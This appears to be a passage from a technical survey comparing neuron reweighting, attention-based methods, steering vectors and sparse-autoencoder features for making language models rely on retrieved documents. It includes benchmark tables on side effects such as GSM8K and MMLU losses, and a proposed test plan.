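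Real search results may mix true and false passages. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) replaced increasing shares of the retrieved text with misleading passages. The accuracy of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 began to fall when only a small part of the text was misleading. When most of the text was misleading, the models often abandoned previously correct answers. The study used few questions and artificial passages, so its results are only a rough guide to real misinformation.

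Someone could also plant instructions in a document to change what a model does, which is known as *prompt injection*. Sun and colleagues warn that following context blindly could increase this risk. Reweighting is a particular concern because its largest gains came on MemoTrap, where the context is an instruction. An edit that makes a model more likely to follow instructions in its prompt could also make it more likely to follow instructions hidden in a web page. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Kim and Park tested this.

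### Larger models and reasoning models

No published test of IRCAN or SCoNE appears to have used a model with more than 13 billion parameters, or one that writes out its reasoning before answering. The 13-billion-parameter tests used artificial conflicts, and the largest models tested with retrieved or supplied passages had about 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used Qwen3 models but switched off their extended reasoning mode. Lee and colleagues tested their related fine-tuning method on a 14-billion-parameter model and describe models with 30 or 70 billion parameters as unexplored.

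The effect of reweighting on a reasoning model is hard to predict. Both groups tuned β on tasks with short answers, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and the edit would affect every one of them. The model might also compare the passages explicitly and identify a false one, which would leave less for the edit to improve. Or the edit might make the model rely on the first passage it reads and base the rest of its reasoning on that mistake.

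## Checking for damage to general ability

Because reweighting also affects prompts without documents, Shi and colleagues ran their edited models on six standard benchmarks. They concluded that IRCAN "rarely impacts" general ability. Most of their scores support this, but a few show serious damage.

### Six benchmarks and nine models

ARC consists of school science questions, and MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, from history to law. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and in Winogrande, it picks which of two nouns completes a sentence. These four benchmarks and TruthfulQA are multiple choice here, so the model only has to rank the options. Only GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires the model to write out an answer. The prompts included five worked examples for every benchmark except TruthfulQA.

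The table gives the change in each score after the edit, in percentage points.

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.00 | +0.29 | −1.08 | +0.56 | −1.27 | +0.46 | −0.18 |
| Amber | −0.85 | +0.08 | +0.62 | +0.24 | +0.08 | −0.46 | −0.05 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | +0.60 | −1.03 | +0.40 | −1.08 | −1.18 | −0.91 | −0.53 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | −2.13 | −2.98 | +0.46 | +1.35 | +0.86 | −10.76 | −2.20 |
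| LLaMA-3-8B | −1.28 | −0.24 | −0.58 | +1.20 | −1.90 | −13.80 | −2.77 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.41 | +0.01 | −0.31 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.00 | +0.05 | −1.65 | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | −0.50 | −0.06 | −8.04 | +0.49 | +0.32 | −1.36 | −1.52 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | +0.09 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.15 | +0.06 |

"Rarely" is accurate as a count, since 49 of the 54 scores moved by less than two points. But some of the drops were large enough to matter to a developer who wanted the model for mathematics or general knowledge. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B fell from 50.7% to 36.9%, losing more than a quarter of its correct answers, and LLaMA-2-13B fell from 23.1% to 12.4%, losing almost half. On MMLU, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct fell from 65.8% to 57.8%.

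These drops barely show in the averages because each benchmark counts for only a sixth of the total. LLaMA-3-8B's loss of 13.8 points on GSM8K lowers its average by just 2.3. Five of the six benchmarks don't require the model to generate text, so the average would also understate any damage that appears mainly in generated text.

The three large drops are not due to chance. Judging by the percentages, LLaMA-3-8B solved 669 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions before the edit and 487 after. A score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Gains or losses of about a point on the smaller benchmarks could easily be noise.

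Some of the unchanged scores are uninformative because they were already too low to fall much. Amber and Gemma-2B-it solved less than 5% of the GSM8K problems before the edit, and Amber's 24% on MMLU is about what guessing among four options would give. The damage occurred in three of the four models with the highest original averages. With so few models, this may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the edit would be safe for a newer, more capable model.

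### What each model gained and lost

The next table compares each model's gain in accuracy on knowledge conflicts with its largest drop on any benchmark. The base models' gains are on MemoTrap. The chat models have two gains, one on COSE_KRE and one on ECARE_KRE.

| Model | Gain on conflicts | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | +31.6 | −1.2 (Winogrande) |
| LLaMA-3-8B | +27.5 | −13.8 (GSM8K) |
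| LLaMA-2-13B | +25.2 | −10.8 (GSM8K) |
| Amber | +16.2 | −0.9 (ARC) |
| Gemma-2B | +1.5 | −1.3 (Winogrande) |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | +8.3, +21.0 | −1.7 (MMLU) |
| Gemma-2B-it | +4.1, +1.9 | −0.3 (Winogrande) |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | +2.8, +0.5 | −8.0 (MMLU) |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | −0.5, +0.9 | −0.02 (TruthfulQA) |

LLaMA-2-7B gained the most on conflicts and lost little general ability, so a large gain doesn't have to come with a large loss. Its GSM8K score was already low, at 13.6%, but it solved only 12 fewer problems after the edit, while LLaMA-2-13B solved 142 fewer and had a smaller gain on conflicts. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct had the worst trade-off, since it lost 8 points on MMLU and gained at most 2.8 on conflicts. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat changed so little on every test that its edit was probably very weak, so its stable scores don't show that a stronger edit would be safe.

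Shi and colleagues chose β and the number of neurons only to maximize accuracy on conflicts, so the tuning did not penalize damage to other abilities. If two settings did equally well on conflicts, the search would not select for the one that left arithmetic intact.

### Which edited model was it?

Shi and colleagues do not specify which edited version of each model they benchmarked. They edited the base models only for MemoTrap, so each has only one possible version. Each chat model has two, one tuned on COSE_KRE and one on ECARE_KRE, and they do not report the β or number of neurons for the version they benchmarked. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's 8-point loss therefore came with a gain of either 2.8 or 0.5 points.

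The task used to identify the neurons may explain which benchmark scores fell. The base models' neurons came from a task in which the model writes a continuation, and these models' two large losses were on GSM8K, the only benchmark that involves writing. The chat models' neurons came from multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct lost 8 points on MMLU, which also uses letters, but almost nothing on ARC and HellaSwag, which the evaluation software scores by the probability of each option's text.

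If the edit had erased knowledge, scores on ARC's science questions should have fallen too. A simpler possibility is that the edit strengthened a neuron that makes the model more likely to answer "A" or "B", the only answers on ECARE_KRE. This would draw MMLU answers away from "C" and "D". This is a guess based on a single large drop. Counting how often the edited model chose each letter would test it, as would scoring MMLU by the text of the options instead of their letters.

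### Why arithmetic might suffer first

A GSM8K solution may run to a hundred tokens or more, and one wrong number can ruin it. Reweighting acts on every one of those tokens. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, all of which must be right, and the edit lowers the chance of getting each one right by 0.32%. The chance of a correct solution then falls by a factor of

$$0.9968^{100}\approx 0.73$$

which is about the size of LLaMA-3-8B's loss. The same edit would make almost no difference to a one-token answer. Real solutions are more forgiving, since many words could change without affecting the result, so the errors on the tokens that matter would have to be more frequent than this.

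Nobody has tested this hypothesis on reweighted models. Huang and colleagues provide some related evidence from a much larger edit, which removes eight whole feed-forward layers. The table compares their trained model with those layers removed, restored at half strength, and fully restored.

| Benchmark | Removed | Half strength | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 54.4 | 63.7 |
| CoQA | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
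| GPQA | 27.9 | 28.8 | 30.6 |

CoQA asks for short answers in a conversation, and GPQA consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions. With the layers removed, the model lost 84% of its GSM8K score and 21% of its CoQA score. The larger loss on GSM8K would be expected if errors accumulate over longer answers, but arithmetic may also depend on those layers for some other reason, such as memorised multiplication facts. The GPQA score barely changed, but guessing among four options would score 25%, so the score had little room to fall.

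The hypothesis does not explain why LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct lost only about a point on GSM8K. The edits to these models may have been weaker, or the edited neurons may have been less involved in writing solutions.

Two other explanations don't involve arithmetic. Shi and colleagues used strict matching, which accepts a final answer only in the required format, so a model that solved the problem but presented the answer differently would get no credit. The prompt also contained five worked examples, and an edit that makes the model rely more on its prompt could lead it to copy numbers or steps from them into a new problem. Reading a sample of the failed solutions would probably distinguish these explanations quickly, but the paper includes none.

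### What SCoNE's tests cover

Kim and Park ran a smaller check of SCoNE on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) and MemoTrap, using prompts without retrieved documents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and edit | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | | | |
| Unedited | 78.19 | 62.20 | 49.15 |
| IRCAN | 77.04 | 60.58 | 58.12 |
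| SCoNE | 76.55 | 59.04 | 65.71 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct** | | | |
| Unedited | 81.00 | 65.70 | 66.56 |
| IRCAN | 81.00 | 66.13 | 66.99 |
| SCoNE | 80.61 | 65.27 | 68.06 |

On Llama, SCoNE gained more than IRCAN on MemoTrap and lost more on the other two tasks. Its 3.2-point loss on ARC-Challenge amounts to 37 of 1,172 questions. Neither edit changed Qwen's results much. Kim and Park conclude that strengthening neurons does not severely degrade general ability and that its effect varies by task. That conclusion is fair for the tasks they tested, but they did not test long-form writing, or mathematics and MMLU, where the largest losses occurred in the earlier work.

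MemoTrap rewards exactly what the edit is meant to do, so it doesn't test general ability. But the neurons were identified using HotpotQA questions with ten documents each, and strengthening them raised accuracy on MemoTrap's proverb task by 16.6 points. At least some of them must therefore do something more general than respond to the format of a retrieval prompt.

The two papers also report different results for IRCAN on the same model. The version Shi and colleagues benchmarked lost 0.5 points on ARC and 0.1 on HellaSwag. The version Kim and Park built, with neurons identified using HotpotQA, lost 1.6 and 1.2 from nearly identical starting scores. Side effects seem to depend on which neurons are reweighted and how strongly, so the absence of damage from one edit is weak evidence that another will be harmless.

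### What SPARK's gates cost

On Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues found that SPARK lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points, from 60.2% to 59.0%, while raising average F1 on questions with documents by 10.9 points. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights raised F1 by a similar amount, 9.5 points, but lowered MMLU accuracy by 5.1. SPARK's MMLU losses were largest in science and mathematics subjects, at 1.7 points, and smallest in the social sciences, at 0.6.

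On five other models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.25 points. For Qwen3-8B, this may only be because the gates had little effect, since F1 rose by less than a point. Llama-3.2-1B provides stronger evidence that a large change in how a model answers questions with documents need not damage its knowledge. Its average F1 on three question sets rose from 22.5 to 54.3, and its MMLU score also rose slightly.

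Li and colleagues credit this to freezing the original model. Penalizing departures from that model's output may also have helped, and reweighting has no such safeguard. But MMLU was their only test of general ability. LLaMA-3-8B lost 0.6 points on MMLU but 13.8 on GSM8K in the same experiment, so a stable MMLU score doesn't rule out damage to arithmetic. Li and colleagues also did not measure IRCAN's effect on MMLU, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

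### Can an edit to a few neurons spread?

Li and colleagues argue that a fixed change to neurons can damage general ability. They write that knowledge is spread over many neurons, and that the neurons a search selects vary with the attribution method and the question. A fixed change also ignores what the model is doing, so it can interfere with a component that is doing useful work. They support most of this by citing earlier research. They did find that IRCAN scored below the unedited model, but this was on questions with documents, so it shows a failure at the intended task rather than a side effect.

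Reweighting could plausibly damage general ability because a reweighted neuron adds a larger multiple of its output vector whenever it is active, whether the text is a search result or an arithmetic problem. The edit would affect only prompts with documents if the neuron were almost inactive without them, but not otherwise. Kim and Park could check this from the question-only activations they recorded for scoring.

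Some evidence also suggests that models do not keep the two kinds of knowledge in separate parts. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the same attention heads encode both memorised and contextual information, whereas earlier researchers had described separate heads for each. This result is about heads, so it supports the argument about neurons only by analogy. *The Knowledge Microscope* is more directly relevant because it reports that one neuron often responds to several unrelated facts.

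The GSM8K column in the first table is still the best direct evidence that these edits can damage unrelated abilities. Strengthening at most 16 neurons, chosen for their effect on the endings of proverbs, greatly reduced two models' ability to solve arithmetic problems. Most of the benchmark scores show that edits often don't cause such damage, and nobody has traced how it happens when they do.

### A test plan for side effects

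Each test below should compare the unedited model with the same edited model that produced the published gains. Testers should state which β, neurons and mining set the edit used.

| Test | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Factual questions with no document | An edit that works by weakening memory in general |
| School mathematics, with and without worked examples in the prompt | Errors that build up over a solution, or copying from the examples |
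| Multiple choice scored by letter, then by the text of the options | A new preference for one letter that looks like lost knowledge |
| Answers of a thousand tokens or more | Repetition, drifting off the subject, or stopping too early |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | Slight damage to fluency that leaves multiple-choice answers unchanged |

The mathematics test should use a model that can already solve a good share of the problems, with both strict and lenient scoring. If only the strict score falls, the edit has disturbed the answer format. If errors accumulate, first mistakes should appear throughout the solutions, and longer solutions should fail more often. Recording where each failed solution first goes wrong would help test this.

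Perplexity is useful because it can detect smaller changes than multiple-choice accuracy can. If the right option's probability falls from 60% to 45% but stays the highest, accuracy doesn't change, but perplexity on text of the same kind would rise. Perplexity can still miss rare but serious failures, so it can't replace the long answers.

Researchers should report results separately for each benchmark, including how many correct answers the edit broke and how many wrong ones it fixed. An edit that breaks 100 answers and fixes 95 lowers the score by only five questions, even though it changed the result on 195. These counts also show how large a drop must be for the test to detect it. If an edit flips the result on a tenth of GSM8K's questions at random, the score will usually stay within 1.7 points of where it started, so a smaller drop is weak evidence of damage.

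Random-neuron controls would help explain any damage. Both groups ran them only on conflicts or on questions with documents. The general tests should include them too, using the same β and random neurons from the same layers that normally contribute about as much to the residual stream as the chosen ones. If reweighting the random neurons does as much harm, the cause is probably the size of the added vectors, and a lower β might fix it. If it does no harm, the chosen neurons probably also serve other functions, and a better selection rule is needed.

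The whole procedure should also be repeated, starting from the scoring step. Kim and Park built ten edits from different HotpotQA samples, and testing all ten on GSM8K would show whether a good result is typical or lucky. Testing the same edits at several values of β would show whether performance with documents improves at a weaker strength than the one at which arithmetic starts to suffer. If so, a developer could choose a strength that keeps most of the benefit and limits the damage.

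## Deciding between neurons and other places to intervene

Besides reweighting feed-forward neurons, researchers have tried to strengthen a document's influence by changing attention heads, adding vectors to the residual stream, and adjusting features that a second network learned to detect. These alternatives appeal partly because some researchers have long suspected that single neurons are the wrong unit to study or edit.

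### The case against single neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations that turned researchers away from neurons. First, a neuron often activates on several unrelated inputs, which *NeuronScope* (2026) gives as a reason why one-line descriptions of neurons tend to be vague. Second, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer. Third, recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons.

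Searches for important neurons add to the doubt. In the causal audit by Eswar and colleagues, two attribution methods gave the highest ranks to largely different parts of a model, yet edits based on either ranking changed the model's behaviour.

Even a stable search could identify the wrong place to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared the layers where a tracing method located a fact with the layers where an edit changed that fact most successfully, and found that the tracing results gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit. Attribution has the same limitation as a guide to reweighting context-aware neurons, because reweighting can push a neuron far beyond the activations that attribution measured. The random controls in both reweighting papers compared neurons only with other neurons, so they don't show that a neuron is a better place to edit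 than an attention head in the same layer.

Models also seem able to work without most of their neurons, as Augenstein's group found in the layers it analysed. If so, it is unclear why any five of them should matter.

### The reply from November 2026

Two groups defended neurons in November 2026. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 is active for a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron's output makes "John" more likely.

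In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They partly agree with the critics about facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

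Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered models with neurons' output vectors and found that this worked about as well as trained methods. Finding the neurons required no training or labels, because an AI agent or a similarity search chose them by what activates them and what they add. Classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better than neurons at detecting harmful text.

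The second defence came from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many small feed-forward blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A language model given a short description of a neuron could distinguish passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

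This looks like the same result that Augenstein's group used to argue against intervening on neurons, but here it supports doing so. Each time the model ran, Tigges and colleagues chose again which activations to remove, keeping the strongest. A neuron that the model doesn't need on most tokens may still be essential on a few.

Their colleague Cammarata goes further in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers believe that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same ones, which they call *superposition*. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why an early image model's neurons were hard to interpret, and that the real causes were flaws in the model's design and in the tools used to study it.

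The Goodfire sparsity figures come from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest OLMo model tested (7 billion parameters) needed about 105,000 neurons, and the largest Granite model (8 billion) needed about 170,000.

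Llama-3-8B is about the same size, so five neurons probably do very little of its normal processing of a document. They could still be an effective place to intervene, because multiplying a neuron's output by seven can change an answer even if the neuron usually contributes little to it.

### Readable neurons and context-aware neurons

Neither group tested neurons chosen for their effect on how a model uses documents, and a neuron can be easy to describe without being useful for this. The "John" neuron, for example, would help only when the answer is John. Counting how often each neuron appears across the mining set should remove most such neurons, but it doesn't measure what the remaining ones add.

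Someone could use Shone and Dunlap's approach to read the output vectors of Kim and Park's five neurons. If those vectors mainly favoured short factual phrases or made refusals less likely, that would explain much of the gain in accuracy without any special sensitivity to documents.

Goodfire's written descriptions would need a harder test than random text. If a neuron is active just before any answer begins, a description saying so would easily pass a random-text test, whether or not the neuron responds to the supplied documents. A description of a context-aware neuron should predict higher activation with supporting documents than with distractors. This difference in activation was mostly small for Kim and Park's neurons.

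The 1% figure does not rule out side effects either. It concerns neurons that add two unrelated concepts at the same moment, and a neuron that always adds one concept could still be active during arithmetic.

The steering result is more directly relevant. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed vector whose strength depends on the input. Reweighting Kim and Park's most active neuron came close to adding a constant vector to every prompt. If neurons' output vectors steer about as well as trained ones, reweighting may work for the same reason as adding a vector.

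### Attention heads

Attention heads can carry whatever answer the document gives, which a neuron can't do because its output vector is fixed. But *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* found that the most influential heads promote memorised and contextual information at the same time, so strengthening one can backfire. Suppose the memorised answer, "China", scores 5 and the document's answer, "India", scores 4, and one head supplies 1.5 of the first score and 1 of the second. Ignoring effects on later layers, doubling that head's output raises the scores to 6.5 and 5, which puts "India" further behind. On another question, the same head might add more to the document's answer than to the memorised one, so editing a single head is unreliable.

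The paper's own method, *JuICE* (short for "Just Run Twice"), identifies a set of more reliable heads and runs the model twice to reduce this overlap. It can push a model towards its memory or the document without fine-tuning. The paper reports better results than earlier methods across 11 datasets and six model architectures. Because of the second run, JuICE takes about as much compute as context-aware decoding (CAD).

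In *CoDA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) change how much attention the model pays to each token. They first look for the layers where answers go wrong, using responses with each token labeled as factual or hallucinated. They give every layer two scores. One measures how closely a response token matches the parts of the document that the layer attends to. The other measures how much the feed-forward layer changes the predicted next token, which they treat as the influence of memory. They then pick layers where memory seems to dominate and where factual and hallucinated tokens differ most.

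The second score goes up when a feed-forward layer changes the prediction, even if the change comes from a context-aware neuron raising the probability of the document's answer. The score would count that neuron's effect as memory. CoDA's analysis therefore assumes that feed-forward layers supply memorised facts, and it can't test whether some of them help the model use documents.

In the chosen layers, CoDA finds the context tokens that receive the most attention and uses them as anchors. Each head describes every token with a *value vector*, the information it would copy from that token. CoDA compares each token's value vector with those of the anchors, rescales the similarity $S_j$ to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the attention on token $j$ by

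$$w_j=w_{\min}+(2-2w_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(S_j-0.5)}}$$

$w_{\min}$ sets the lowest possible weight and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes. For example, with $w_{\min}=0.5$ and $\tau=10$, the most similar token gets 1.49 times its usual attention, the least similar gets 0.51 times, and a token halfway between keeps its usual attention.

CoDA thus boosts tokens that resemble the ones the model already attends to most. This should help when a long prompt contains a good passage and a lot of unrelated text. But if the model attends most to a false passage, CoDA would strengthen that passage's influence.

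Shi, Xie and colleagues tested CoDA on CoFaithfulQA, the main test for ParamMute. Their averages for the unedited model and ParamMute match those Huang and colleagues published for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so these results are directly comparable. The table gives average context recall over the six question sets.

| Method | What it changes | Context recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | Nothing | 63.4 |
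| COIECD | Word choice, when it detects a conflict | 62.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights | 67.8 |
| ReDeEP | Feed-forward activations, by a fixed factor | 68.1 |
| DDR | Weights, by training on rewards | 69.5 |
| ParamMute | Feed-forward layers, plus training | 69.5 |
| CoDA | Attention | 72.0 |

CoDA has the best average without training the model. DDR had slightly higher recall on Natural Questions, and COIECD on TriviaQA, although the paper claims that CoDA has the highest recall on all six sets. CoDA led ParamMute by 2.0 to 3.4 points on every set.

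When Shi, Xie and colleagues added unrelated passages to the prompt, CoDA's recall fell less than the unedited model's or ReDeEP's. The correct evidence was always present, so the test covers irrelevant passages but not false documents. All the models were from the Llama family.

CoDA made answers 15% to 17% slower. The slowdown could be larger in a commercial system, because fast attention software usually doesn't store the full table of attention weights that CoDA needs.

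### Steering vectors

A steering vector pushes the whole residual stream in one direction. For *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, took 1,501 questions with altered documents and recorded the residual stream $h$ at the last token of two prompts. One contained an instruction $s$ to answer only from the document, the document $c$ and the question $q$. The other contained only the question. The vector is the average difference:

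$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum\big[h(s,c,q)-h(q)\big]$$

ContextFocus adds $2v$ to the residual stream in one middle layer at every token as the model generates its answer. Anand and colleagues chose that layer by testing every layer on 200 other questions.

Neuron scoring starts from a similar contrast but uses it only to choose neurons, whereas ContextFocus adds back the whole difference, regardless of which heads or neurons produced it.

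In the main test, ConFiQA, the model must answer according to a document containing false facts. The table compares the percentage of responses that contain the document's answer under ContextFocus and under the "in Bob's opinion" prompt.

| Model and questions | Unedited | Opinion prompt | ContextFocus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| One step | 35.3 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
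| Several steps, one false fact | 30.2 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| Several steps, several false facts | 12.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| **Mistral-7B-Instruct** | | | | |
| One step | 58.9 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |
| Several steps, one false fact | 29.3 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 51.4 |
| Several steps, several false facts | 19.7 | 37.1 | 35.1 | 50.6 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct** | | | | |
| One step | 47.3 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 74.7 |
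| Several steps, one false fact | 37.1 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 54.5 |
| Several steps, several false facts | 28.8 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 53.4 |

Steering helped every model, including one with 70 billion parameters, far larger than any in the reweighting tests. But it did not always beat rewording the prompt. On multi-step questions, the reworded prompt alone did better than steering alone for both Mistral and the 70B model. Combining the two was best in seven of the nine rows, but on Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than steering alone on multi-step questions.

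When every method used the opinion prompt, ContextDPO, which fine-tunes a model on 13,500 examples, still beat ContextFocus in all six comparisons on the two smaller models.

Anand and colleagues also built separate vectors for the document and the instruction. On another set of altered questions, the document vector raised the rate of document-based answers from 55.5% to 67.0%, the instruction vector raised it to 64.0%, and the full vector raised it to 75.4%. Much of what the contrast captures is therefore a response to being told to use the document. This adds to the concern that some of Kim and Park's neurons also respond to the instruction.

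The paper concludes that contrasting the document and the instruction jointly is critical. But the full vector is exactly the sum of the other two:

$$h(s,c,q)-h(q)=\big[h(c,q)-h(q)\big]+\big[h(s,c,q)-h(c,q)\big]$$

It is probably longer than either, so at the same multiplier it would push the model harder. A fairer test would tune the multiplier separately for each vector.

As with reweighting, pushing too hard makes the responses worse. On 1,000 ConFiQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the document's answer 70.8% of the time with a multiplier of 2, but 57.3% with 3 and 24.3% with 4. At 4, more than half of the responses contained obvious repetition.

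ContextFocus needs only one run of the model. Llama-3.1-8B took an average of 1.25 seconds to answer with steering and 1.91 seconds without, but the steered answers were half as long. The time per token was higher with steering, by about 30% on Llama and about 11% on Mistral, though fixed overhead may explain some of this.

A shorter answer can be worse. When a document said that John Williams composed the score for *Titanic*, the unsteered model answered that the composer was James Horner, "not John Williams, as mentioned in the context". With steering, the model just named Williams. The test counts this as an improvement, but a user with an unreliable search system would have lost a correct answer and a warning about the document.

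*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives another reason to test each strength separately. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. He trained these vectors to do this, so ordinary ones may be more predictable. Still, a developer can't assume that doubling a steering vector, or combining it with reweighted neurons, will strengthen the same effect.

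### Copying and recalling

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to use one vector to steer a model either toward copying from its context or toward answering from memory. They wrote pairs of short contexts that mention the same wrong answer. In one pair, the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on. The relevant context states that it is on the continent of Dublin, and the irrelevant one mentions Dublin's gardening season. The vector is the average activation for irrelevant contexts minus the average for relevant ones. Adding it should make the model treat a relevant statement as irrelevant and answer from memory, while subtracting it should make the model treat a passing mention as relevant and copy it.

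They found it easier to induce copying than to restore the memorised answer. Inducing copying took a strength of 3, with little loss of fluency, and worked whether they applied the vector at the wrong answer, the subject of the question or the last token. Restoring the memorised answer took a strength of 30, made the text less fluent, and worked only when they applied the vector at the wrong answer.

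"Easier" does not mean more successful here. On PopQA, steering Gemma2-2B towards memory produced the correct answer up to 66% of the time, while steering it towards copying produced the wrong answer planted in the context up to 34% of the time. Steering towards memory also had the higher success rate in the other two models. The two tasks were not equivalent, however, because the copying test used vague contexts that never stated the wrong answer as a fact.

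The copying result suggests a risk in strengthening a model's use of documents. After a small push, the models copied wrong answers from sentences unrelated to the question, and distractors in search results are often sentences like these. Steering towards memory would protect against false documents, but it requires knowing which word in the prompt is false.

Farahani and colleagues also traced the effect through the Gemma model. Steering towards memory immediately reduced attention to the wrong answer, and attention to the subject of the question then rose. Changes in the feed-forward layers were slight and statistically weak. This suggests that attention determines whether a model uses memory or the context, but the models had only 1 or 2 billion parameters and the contexts were artificial.

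### Sparse-autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hoped features would be easier to interpret than neurons, since each feature can draw on many neurons.

SpARE, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, applies this to knowledge conflicts. As Farahani and colleagues describe it, SpARE finds features that correlate with whether a model relies on the document or on its memory, then changes those features to favour either source. Unlike reweighting, it can therefore work in both directions. But it requires an autoencoder trained for that model and has to pass activations through it while the model runs.

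Sparsity is now a weaker reason to choose autoencoder features over neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computation as features do. For steering, the 2025 benchmark AxBench found that features did worse than simple baselines, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the test understated how well features steer and that they can outperform those baselines. None of these results concerns retrieved documents.

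### Which conditions favour each method

Anand, Shi, Xie, Farahani and their colleagues did not compare their methods with reweighted neurons. The closest to a direct comparison is the MemoTrap test of inference-time intervention, but that method steers attention heads towards true statements, so it was not a strong baseline for a task about following the prompt. The methods' resource use and requirements are easier to compare.

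| Method | What it needs beforehand | Cost while answering |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron reweighting (SCoNE) | 100 questions with documents, and a search for β | None |
| CoDA | Responses with each token labelled factual or hallucinated | 15–17% more time |
| ContextFocus | 1,501 questions with altered documents, and 200 more to choose a layer | One vector addition per token |
| SpARE | A trained autoencoder, and examples of conflicts | Running the autoencoder |

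A developer without access to a model's weights can change only the prompt or, if the service returns enough token probabilities, the decoding. Changing the prompt is worth trying first even with access to the weights, because it takes almost no effort and beat ContextFocus in four of the nine comparisons above.

Reweighting suits a model that mostly answers short questions from reliable documents and has to run on standard software without added delay. The evidence is strongest for Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reweighting is a poor choice for a general assistant, because the edit stays on during arithmetic and ordinary conversation. If β multiplies only the output vector, a developer could avoid this by scaling the neurons' activations at run time only for prompts with documents, but would lose the convenience of a permanent edit.

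A steering vector suits a system that handles both kinds of request better, because the developer can set the multiplier to zero when there is no document. It is also the only one of these methods with results here on a 70-billion-parameter model. ContextFocus makes sense when the model must follow the document even if it contradicts what the model learned in training, as with a company's current price list.

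CoDA is the best-supported choice for long prompts that mix a correct passage with unrelated ones, provided that the model is a Llama and a slowdown of about a sixth is acceptable. JuICE and SpARE are more attractive when a developer sometimes wants the model to answer from memory instead of the prompt, though SpARE is practical mainly for models that already have a good autoencoder.

If the documents may be false, a constant push towards them is the wrong approach anywhere in the network. The system needs to judge each document, either before the model reads it or inside the model, as SPARK's gates are meant to do. Fine-tuning is also a serious option if there are enough labelled examples and the means to train. ContextDPO's results suggest that fine-tuning can still beat a steering vector when both use a good prompt.
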